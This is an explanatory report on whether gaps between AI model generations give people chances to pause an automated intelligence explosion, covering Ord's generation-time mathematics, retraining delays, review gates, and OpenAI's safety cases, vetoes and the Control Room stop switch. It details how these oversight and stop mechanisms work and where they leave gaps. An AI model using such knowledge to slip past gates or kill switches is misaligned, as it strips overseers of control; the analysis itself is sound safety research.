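# Whether successive AI model generations give people chances to pause an automated intelligence explosion

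## Two pictures of self-improving AI, and what counts as a pause point

An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time nobody had a working example to study. Many who wrote about it pictured one program rewriting itself faster and faster, with no point at which anyone else could intervene. Developers now instead train a model, test it, put it to use and then train another, with the older model doing much of the work on the newer one. The gaps between models look like chances to stop the process, or at least to inspect it and change its course. Whether they are depends on how developers make the models and on what counts as a chance to stop.

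### The program that rewrites itself

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

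Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, states explicitly that the process repeats, which Good had left implicit. One AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research. Good's argument applies equally whether a machine edits itself or designs a separate successor, and Ord calls both "recursive self-improvement".

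The picture of a single self-editing program owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about "seed AI" around 2001. A seed AI is an imagined program that understands its own design and keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. It might start well below human level in most respects, but it must be able to read its own code, find a change that would make it reason better, and make that change. Each improvement then helps it find the next. Yudkowsky also worried about whether the program's goals would survive all this editing. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related but more formal idea, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial.

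Such a program has no built-in moment for outsiders to step in. The same running process makes each improvement and receives it, so each edit leads straight into the search for the next, with no finished product in between. The program's owners could cut the power, or write in a rule that halts it every so often. But they would have to pick the moment themselves, perhaps while the program was changing faster than they could follow, and if they did nothing the editing would go on.

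Some people still describe self-improving AI this way. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Goldstein predicts that AI will "continuously modify and perfect its own code", compressing innovation "from months to literally seconds" and making the development of advanced models instantaneous. Goldstein does not explain how rewriting code would produce a newly trained model in seconds. Goldstein also writes that new models now appear every four months on average, but does not explain how progress through separate models would turn into continuous self-modification.

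Goldstein also misreads one of the numbers in the article. He writes that by April 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, could run its own operating code fifty-two times faster than eleven months before. The number comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, and measures how much Claude could speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic gives each new Claude model such code and asks it to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is a striking gain in one research skill, but the test didn't involve Claude's own code, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training.

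### How developers make a model now

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Work on a new model starts with planning, when staff choose its size, its data and the chips it will use, usually after many small experiments. The model then goes through pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. During pretraining, staff save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that developers can use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, to forecast how strong the model will be after this stage. This gives them some idea of the model's strength before pretraining ends.

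Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and actions. According to Kaplan, post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful, honest assistants.

Then the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model (internal deployment), often before release. Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees in March 2026 on how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, and its charts mark "internal access" to the model separately from its launch. If the company decides to release the model to customers, that comes next. By then the staff may well be planning the next run.

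The loop closes through the tools those staff use. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, as Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports. This is self-improvement only in a loose sense. When Claude writes a better training program, Claude's weights stay exactly as they were. The benefit goes to whichever model the developer trains with the new program, and somebody has to run that training. (A developer can also improve an existing model, by further post-training or by changing its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. That is the main complication in the tidy picture of separate runs.)

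This is far from seed AI, as a classification by Weston and Foerster (2025) shows. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* lists five things that a learning system might change about itself: its weights, its training data, its objective, its architecture and its overall code. Ordinary pretraining changes only the weights. A model that learns from problems it sets itself also changes its data, and one that grades its own answers also changes its objective. Only full recursive self-improvement, where a system designs ever more capable versions of itself, changes all five, and Weston and Foerster called that vision "currently theoretical" in 2025.

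### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

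By September 2026, Claude's share of contributions to Anthropic's codebase had passed 90%, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from Anthropic's filing for its share offering, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 金融界. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) also gives the 90% figure in its headline. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% may come from a difference in what was counted, since Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more in the spring when including scripts and experimental code.

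Code is only part of AI research, however. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which attempts to measure all of the company's AI research and development. It reports that Claude "leads" 26% of that work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August and ran none of it with full autonomy.

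To arrive at the 26% figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated its automation from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people). The scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that has used it to rate more than sixty AI research tasks. The same exercise put the share of work that Claude led in February at under 1%. The increase between February and July is too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings, but a Claude model was rating Claude's own work, and leading 26% of the work doesn't necessarily mean producing 26% of the progress.

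An outside estimate of Anthropic's progress is much smaller than the code figures would suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, if an engineer can contribute 45 times the code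 while the company progresses only twice as fast, code output does not directly measure the pace of progress.

The work left to people is mostly choosing the problems and judging the results. In one project Anthropic describes, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the question and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

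Claude's judgement about what to try next is improving too, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

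For now, people do the part of the work where a decision to go on or turn back would naturally be made. They are under growing pressure as they do it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code to review.

### Delays, pause points and gates

Discussions of AI pacing often confuse bottlenecks with chances to stop.

A generation is a model produced by a major new training run, not an update to an existing model. Version numbers don't reliably distinguish the two, because companies assign them to both. Generation time is the length of one cycle of the loop in which an AI helps produce a better AI, and much of Ord's mathematics depends on whether it can shrink towards zero.

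A pause point is a moment when progress stops unless someone decides to continue, and when there is something to examine before deciding. A delay alone is not enough. A three-month pretraining run delays the next model by three months, but if the following run starts automatically as soon as the chips are free, nobody has to decide anything. A shortage of chips or electricity also slows progress without requiring a decision, though any delay can usefully give people time to think. A pause point can be quite short. If nothing proceeds until a named group has reviewed the test results and approved, an afternoon might count, though it may not be long enough to review them properly.

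A pause point also requires something to examine, which rules out decisions like a board's approval of next year's chip budget. Every later model depends on that decision, but the board has only plans and forecasts to go on because it cannot test a model that does not exist yet. It may have good reasons to refuse the money, but the new model's behavior cannot be one of them.

Anthropic's code review is somewhere in between. If the human reviewers fall behind, that is only a delay. But if no change can go in until a reviewer with the power to refuse it has read it, each change meets a very small pause point. One of the readers at this checkpoint is now an AI, an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge. That may well be good engineering, since Anthropic estimates in retrospect that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents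 on its public site.

Pause points can be natural or imposed. A natural pause point results from how developers build models. A training run ends with a set of weights, and no stronger model appears until somebody commits chips and staff to making one. An imposed pause point exists because a company policy or a law requires it. Ord lists several possible restrictions that would create imposed pause points or have a similar effect, including enforced pauses at set levels of capability and limits on how much capability may rise in a month. Pauses are usually imposed through a gate, which is a rule that forbids the next step until a specified review has been passed.

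A gate can sit at a natural pause point, as when a company requires a safety review before each release, or it can impose a pause point where the technology has none. A seed AI could have only imposed pause points. Development stops at a natural pause point if nobody acts, whereas an imposed one requires somebody to write the rule, recognize when it applies, and enforce it against people who want to continue. Anthropic observes that a credible coordinated pause between companies must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Any gate must specify these things, including one inside a single firm.

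### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that present-day AI development offers better chances to stop than seed AI would can now be put as an argument.

1. Gains in capability come in separate training runs.
2. Each run needs a fresh decision.
3. People can examine the finished model before it does more research.
4. People have the time, authority and will to act on what they find.

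If all of these hold, every generation brings a real chance to pause an automated intelligence explosion. The argument has some force because a model does not become its successor by writing good code, and because people only need to look at each model when it arrives, not predict how capable the next one will be.

But the argument fails if any one of its premises does. The premise that gains come from separate runs weakens to the extent that developers get them by improving models they already have. The premise about fresh decisions is true in the sense that somebody must start every run, but a decision is fresh in the sense that matters only if the company could still decide not to go ahead. A company that has already booked the chips and announced the schedule may have made up its mind long before. An AI system might also come to make the decision itself. Anthropic says that the human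 role is narrowing at each step of development, and in the most automated of the three futures it sketches, people move mainly into oversight and verification.

The premise about examination depends partly on whether people examine a model before it starts work on its successor. Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for research while it was still an internal model, so an examination that waits for release comes after that work has started. The premise also depends on what tests can reveal, which no definition can settle.

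Informed readers will probably disagree most about the premise about time, authority and will, which concerns people and institutions more than machines. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still expect a company to find a worrying result, note it, and go ahead.

Weston and Foerster would add that there is no reason to wait for the end of a run. They want people and AI systems to do the research together, because they think people who take part at each step of the loop have more opportunities to guide it. They quote advocates of AI that learns autonomously from its own experience, who concede that such learning "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". On this view, the number of chances to intervene depends on how much of the work people keep, and the boundary between generations is only the most visible chance. That seems right, but a researcher who can redirect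 one experiment cannot necessarily halt a company's next model.

Even a sound argument would not show how useful each chance to pause is, because its premises do not limit how much capability can rise from one generation to the next. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could enable larger jumps per release, and so take away society's opportunity to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems before it meets very powerful ones. If a given rise in capability takes two generations instead of ten, people get two chances instead of ten to see what is coming and decide whether to pause.

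## How long each generation takes as research speeds up

The number of chances to pause also depends on how long a generation lasts. If developers need a year to build the next model, people have a year to study the current one. If AI systems take over the research and the year shrinks to a month and then a week, there are still boundaries between models, but they may pass too quickly for anyone to use. Much of the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concerns whether generation times can keep shrinking like this, and what follows if they can't.

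### The continuous equation

Ord starts from an equation that is common in recent models of self-improving AI:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of AI capability, t is time, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every month, and if r is 1, it rises by the same percentage, which is exponential growth. Values in between give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential.

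When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability passes every finite level. Take r = 2, with k and the starting capability both equal to 1. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t), so capability is twice its starting level at t = 0.5, ten times at t = 0.9 and a hundred times at t = 0.99. The formula has no value at t = 1, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation may fit well for a while, perhaps across a very large rise in capability, until some limit makes it stop fitting.

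The exponent comes from the economics of innovation, in particular a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. In that model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because they duplicate each other's work (measured by a parameter λ, at most 1), and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out (measured by a parameter β, greater than 0). With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down. But when AI does the research, a more efficient AI also means more AI researchers on the same chips, so the workforce grows along with A. The exponent is then r = 1 + λ − β, and there is an asymptote whenever λ is larger than β.

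In this equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a power of A. If the rate of improvement is A log A instead, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but never reaches an asymptote. Such cases fall within a narrow range in continuous time, and they would matter little if the feedback loop really were continuous.

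### From curves to steps

A feedback loop takes time to go round, so growth comes in steps. Ord compares it to a microphone too close to a speaker, where the volume jumps each time the sound gets back to the microphone. At a distance of 30 metres, the jumps are about a tenth of a second apart, and a smooth curve describes the rising noise well enough. When each step lasts months, as it can when an AI helps to train its successor, a smooth curve may be misleading.

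The discrete version of the equation is

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where A(n) is capability after n trips around the loop and f gives the gain from the next trip. Suppose the gain is the square of current capability, which in the continuous equation produces an asymptote. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. That is extraordinary growth, but every number in the sequence is finite, and no finite number of steps gets to infinity. The same is true for any f, however steep.

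To turn steps into dates, Ord gives the nth trip a generation time T(n). The date at which generation n is finished is then T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n). This makes it possible to say exactly when growth has a vertical asymptote. It does so if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations;
- capability grows without bound as the generations go by.

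Capability passes every level by some finite date exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability has no ceiling. If the total is infinite, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations can't lift it past that ceiling. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations fit in before some date, and together they raise capability past every level.

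An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays below some limit. Suppose the first generation takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years. If the later ones instead take a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, ten generations take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2, a thousand take 7.5, and the total eventually passes any limit, even though the times still shrink towards zero.

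Whether the loop produces a singularity depends almost entirely on how quickly generation times shrink, and hardly at all on the size of the gains. Ord compares two loops. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies capability by an enormous factor, 2^A, yet there is no asymptote. In the second, generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and there is an asymptote even though the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

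The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Computing speeds had long been doubling at regular intervals. If AI researchers running on those computers did the work of improving them, each doubling in speed would halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and speed would grow without limit within four years. Ord calls this an instructive toy, since building faster chips also takes money and factories, and physics limits how fast they can get.

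### A floor under the generation time

If each generation must take at least some minimum time, such as 30 days, at most twelve can fit into a year however capable the AI systems are, so there can be no asymptote. Ord thinks a minimum of some kind is very likely. The loops that could contribute to an intelligence explosion vary widely in length. Developing a new chipmaking technology takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and an AI redesigning its own scaffold takes seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out soon if nothing else improved.

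Capability can grow very fast even if there is a minimum generation time. If each generation doubled capability and took 30 days, capability would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. The gains per generation could also grow, which is why Ord insists on distinguishing generation time from doubling time. If a new model arrived every 30 days and successive models multiplied capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time would fall from 30 days to 15, then 7.5, then less than four, while the generation time stayed the same. People would still have a chance to pause every 30 days, but each time they would have to deal with a far bigger jump in capability than the time before.

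Ord finds it quite plausible that capability will first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially as AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, until capability began to level off. Even a simple speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

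The minimum delay also does not guarantee a pause point, meaning a moment when somebody decides whether to continue. Ord applies "generation time" to every feedback loop, including loops without distinct generations of AI, so the mathematics can show that an explosion must take a certain time without showing that it includes such a moment.

### What a few months of data can show

Knowing early on whether an asymptote lay ahead would be useful, but both conditions in the theorem concern the entire sequence of generations, and observers only ever see the beginning of it. If the last three generations took 90, 45 and 22.5 days, the next might take 11 days, or the process might already be close to a minimum of 20 days.

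Capability data have the same weakness. Ord gives the example of a growth rate that rises from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. In the standard equation, however, rising percentages like these imply an asymptote. Ord thinks evidence of increasing returns should still make an explosion seem more likely, but not much more. Measurements of intelligence are also rough, and near the borderline small errors would completely change the prediction.

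In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

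That is strong evidence of a recent acceleration. It can't show whether the acceleration will continue, because the steeper line covers less than a year and, being straight, has a constant slope. It also doesn't distinguish larger gains per generation from shorter generations, the distinction that matters most in Ord's theorem. Loss can't fall below zero, so a graph of it must eventually flatten out even if the models' ability to do research keeps rising.

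Other measures mislead in the opposite direction. Engineers often record the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI becomes perfectly reliable at some set of tasks, this number goes to infinity. That looks like a singularity on a graph, but Ord points out that the AI might still lack important abilities the tasks didn't test. Generation times are at least easier to define than intelligence, and Ord suggests that leading developers should have to report them.

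### Retraining as a delay

Pretraining may well set the minimum time per generation. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined this in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note written before most of the 2026 developments. He supposes that AI has fully automated AI research and that all further progress comes from software, meaning better algorithms and other improvements that need no extra chips. He asks how much the need to train new models would slow that progress.

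Davidson's central estimate is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, each cycle has two steps, improving the software and then training a model with it. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software halve the research time. A sixth doubling halves the training time if developers use it to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one.

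Retraining has a small effect because it adds only one to the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. If that number is five without retraining, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. With retraining the number is six, and each doubling takes about 11% less time. The times add up to a finite total in both cases, and the total is about a fifth larger with retraining. This matches Davidson's conclusion that acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect would be much larger in an extreme scenario where software had to double only once to double the pace, because retraining would raise the number from one to two.

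Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, derives the figure of five software doublings per doubling of pace from two rough estimates. The first is that doubling the number of AI researchers working in parallel raises the pace of progress by only 0.3 of a doubling. The second is that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software 2.5 times, which they take as typical of the cases in which progress accelerates. Each doubling of software then raises the pace by 0.3 × (1 − 1/2.5), or 0.18 of a doubling, so the pace doubles after five or six software doublings. But their median across all cases is 1.2 rather than 2.5, and with that value the pace takes about twenty software doublings to double. They also give a 40% chance that progress doesn't accelerate at all after its initial jump.

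Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations with and without the additional doubling for retraining. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. For ten years of progress, it was 19% with retraining and 17% without. Retraining raises these chances slightly because developers can let training runs get longer again when software progress is slowing down, which softens the slowdown.

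This result depends on training runs continuing to get shorter as research speeds up, which requires developers to be able to spread training across enough chips. Ord expects training time to reach a limit that further efficiency gains can't lower, which would end the acceleration early. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the developer never stops to let people understand what has happened, make sure the work is safe or assess legal risks, so their simulations describe the speed of an intelligence explosion that nobody tries to pause.

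In spreadsheets that accompany the earlier note, Davidson finds much longer delays. He assumes that research is automated suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days and algorithms are doubling in efficiency every month, about ten times as fast as when he wrote. In one spreadsheet, every improvement takes effect immediately, as might be possible with better prompts or tools. In the other, improvements have to be trained into the model. The results below are the months until software becomes infinite in the calculation, which real software would never do.

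| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day initial run | Retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With three doublings, retraining extends the timeline from 5 months to 16 if the initial run lasts 100 days, and to 10 if it lasts 30. Davidson attributes the difference from the 20% figure to how long training runs are at the start. If AI automates research gradually, developers will already have shortened their runs by the time progress is very fast. If automation comes as a surprise, they start with long runs, which slow progress. He concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become much shorter beforehand, or developers can improve existing models a lot without retraining them.

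The eleven extra months would give people more time to keep up, but no boundary between generations at which to pause, because the spreadsheet has one AI in continuous training rather than a series of finished models. Half of the computing goes to training this AI and the other half to finding better algorithms. Each day's training adds to the total the AI has already received, and better algorithms make each new day count for more. At first this changes little, since 60 more days of training can't do much to a total built up over 100 days. Later, the new training far exceeds everything that came before.

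Ege Erdil, another researcher who models AI progress, built a version in which developers must train each new model from scratch. Davidson mentions it in a single line without reporting its results. When training starts from scratch, none of the computation used to train the old model carries over, and an algorithm discovered during a run may have to wait for the next one. Capability then rises in steps, each ending with a finished model. Only Erdil's version has these boundaries, which somebody could turn into pause points. Delays would probably be longer too, though how much longer would depend on when developers chose to begin each run.

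The need for better training data may also lengthen the cycle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that developers now improve their data using human work, for example by paying experts to demonstrate tasks. Once AI systems are better than the experts, the systems will have to produce better data themselves, from scratch. The article predicts that this will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

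### How long training runs last

The length of the training run is known for only some models. Epoch AI's table of training times lists 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 95 for GPT-4 in 2023, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 and 90 for Grok 3 in early 2025. It has no entries for 2026 models.

In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4 times a year. The largest runs suggest that much of this growth came early. Six models in the table took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and all six runs lasted between 89 and 104 days. If training time had grown 1.4 times a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3's run would have lasted about 180 days, but it took half that. Six models is a small sample, and developers choose which training times to disclose, but the biggest runs seem to have stayed at about three months rather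 than growing steadily.

Economics limits how long a training run is worth making. In 2022, Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculated this limit for a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. A developer who starts later gets better chips for the same money but has less time to use them. If chips improve at a rate g per year and the run lasts L years, a slight delay adds computation at rate g and loses it at rate 1/L. The gain and loss balance when L = 1/g. At the rate of hardware progress that Epoch AI estimated then, 0.281 a year, the best length was 3.55 years.

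That simplest case left out progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's later estimate includes it, with algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. As continuous rates these are about 1.1 and 0.3, and one divided by their sum gives a limit of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range of about 6 to 14 months. It projected that training times would reach the limit around May 2027 if they kept growing.

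Faster research would lower this limit. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, as Davidson assumes, and the rate of hardware progress did not change, the formula would give a longest worthwhile run of about 42 days. A developer who started a 100-day run under these conditions would finish it with badly outdated algorithms, unless staff could add new ones during the run. Training times have grown since 2020, but an intelligence explosion would give developers a strong reason to shorten them.

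The final training run takes up only part of each generation. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers first run experiments at various sizes, produce synthetic data, test which ideas work, and train models they never release. In 2025, Davidson put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, when training runs took about three months. Most of the time a developer could save by speeding up the cycle therefore lay outside the final run.

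### A fixed review in a shrinking cycle

The delays discussed so far all come from technology or cost. A developer or a government could also slow the cycle deliberately by forbidding the next training run until people have spent a set time examining the latest model. A made-up example shows what happens to such a review as research speeds up.

Suppose the first training run takes 90 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before. For simplicity, assume no time passes between runs. Six generations then take about 177 days, and the total stays below 180 however many more follow. If capability grows without bound over these generations, it has a vertical asymptote at day 180.

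Now add a 30-day review after every run.

| Generation | Training (days) | Training plus review (days) | Review's share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 120 | 25% |
| 2 | 45 | 75 | 40% |
| 3 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 57% |
| 4 | 11.3 | 41.3 | 73% |
| 5 | 5.6 | 35.6 | 84% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 32.8 | 91% |

With the reviews, six generations take 357 days, about twice as long as without them. More importantly, no cycle can take less than 30 days, so the generation times no longer add up to a finite total, and by Ord's theorem the asymptote is gone. On day 180, when the process without reviews would have run through infinitely many generations, the second model is still under review. The people who impose the rule only need to make sure that the next run doesn't start before the review ends. They don't need to know how fast research is going or how capable the next model will be.

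As training gets faster, the same review rule takes up a growing share of each cycle. Dropping the review would shorten the first cycle by a quarter, but it would make the sixth almost twelve times as fast. A competitor that skipped reviews and trained a model every 2.8 days could finish ten more generations while the careful developer was examining one. The review itself hasn't changed by the sixth cycle, and it may well have become more necessary. But it now accounts for nearly all the waiting, so managers trying to save time would find it hard not to look there first.

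Companies already avoid long steps when they are in a hurry. Epoch AI believes competition was one reason OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5. A larger pretraining run would have taken months and then required more post-training. If competition can lead a company to skip a technical step that would make its models stronger, it can presumably also lead the company to skip a review, which has no such benefit.

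The example also doesn't specify what the developer's AI systems do during the 30 days. If the gate covers only training, those systems can use the time to develop better algorithms for the next run. The number of generations stays the same, but each may bring a bigger jump in capability than it would without the wait. To limit the jumps as well, the rule would have to cover research or cap how much more capable the next model may be.

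One compromise is to make each review a third as long as its run. The first review would still take 30 days, and every review would take up a quarter of its cycle, so the pressure to drop reviews would not build up in the same way. But the sixth review would last less than a day, and the generation times would again add up to a finite total of 240 days, so the asymptote would return.

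## The decisions between one model and the next

The made-up review rule applies only once, between the end of one training run and the start of the next. Real developers make separate decisions about whether to commit chips to a training run, continue it at a checkpoint, give the model to their own staff, release it to customers, and use it to help develop its successor. At each later decision people know more about the model, but a refusal prevents less. Executives who turn down a training run have only forecasts to go on, but they prevent the model from existing. By the time they consider a release, they have weeks of tests and records of use, but the model may have been helping with research for months.

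### Committing chips to a run

A company's leaders decide which large training runs to fund, using the results of small experiments, forecasts of pretraining loss, and whatever staff learned from the previous model. If they refuse to fund a run, they stop everything that would have followed, including any research the new model would have done. But like the approval of a chip budget, this decision becomes a full pause point only if the company first produces something to examine.

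In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while staff trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as their developers intend. Small runs are imperfect evidence about large ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

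The following month OpenAI proposed making such evidence routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how risky a system is, like those other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

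*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The safety case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

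The individual veto is a strong rule because one reviewer can stop the process without persuading a majority, as most committees would require. However, all the reviewers are OpenAI executives, and presumably most of them want the next model to exist. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The requirement concerns reinforcement learning, so a pretraining run could apparently begin without a safety case.

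### Continuing at a checkpoint

A training run continues until somebody stops it, so saving a checkpoint lets staff test the model but doesn't by itself pause training. During the run, staff can watch the loss fall, test a copy of the weights and read any alerts from monitoring systems. If they stop the run, they prevent the stronger model that the rest of it would have produced, but they still have the checkpoint, which they can use or resume training from later.

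OpenAI has arranged for training to stop by default in some circumstances. Under its September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, 卜 reports. A later OpenAI document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), describes Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, even if the researchers' own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research jobs stops too, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

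This switch cuts off model output, which stops reinforcement learning because it needs a constant supply of output to grade. The switch would presumably leave a pretraining run going, since pretraining doesn't need that output. The automatic pause and Control Room are also designed for emergencies, and neither requires anyone to examine a run that appears to be going well.

Scheduled tests could fill that gap. In its first draft policy on severe risks, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to run tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so it doubles on the same chips if a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation. The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is less specific. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, OpenAI will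 select "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess.

### Letting staff use the model

OpenAI keeps new models in isolated computing environments during what it calls the research stage. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before staff can use it outside these environments. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, may check the decision, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

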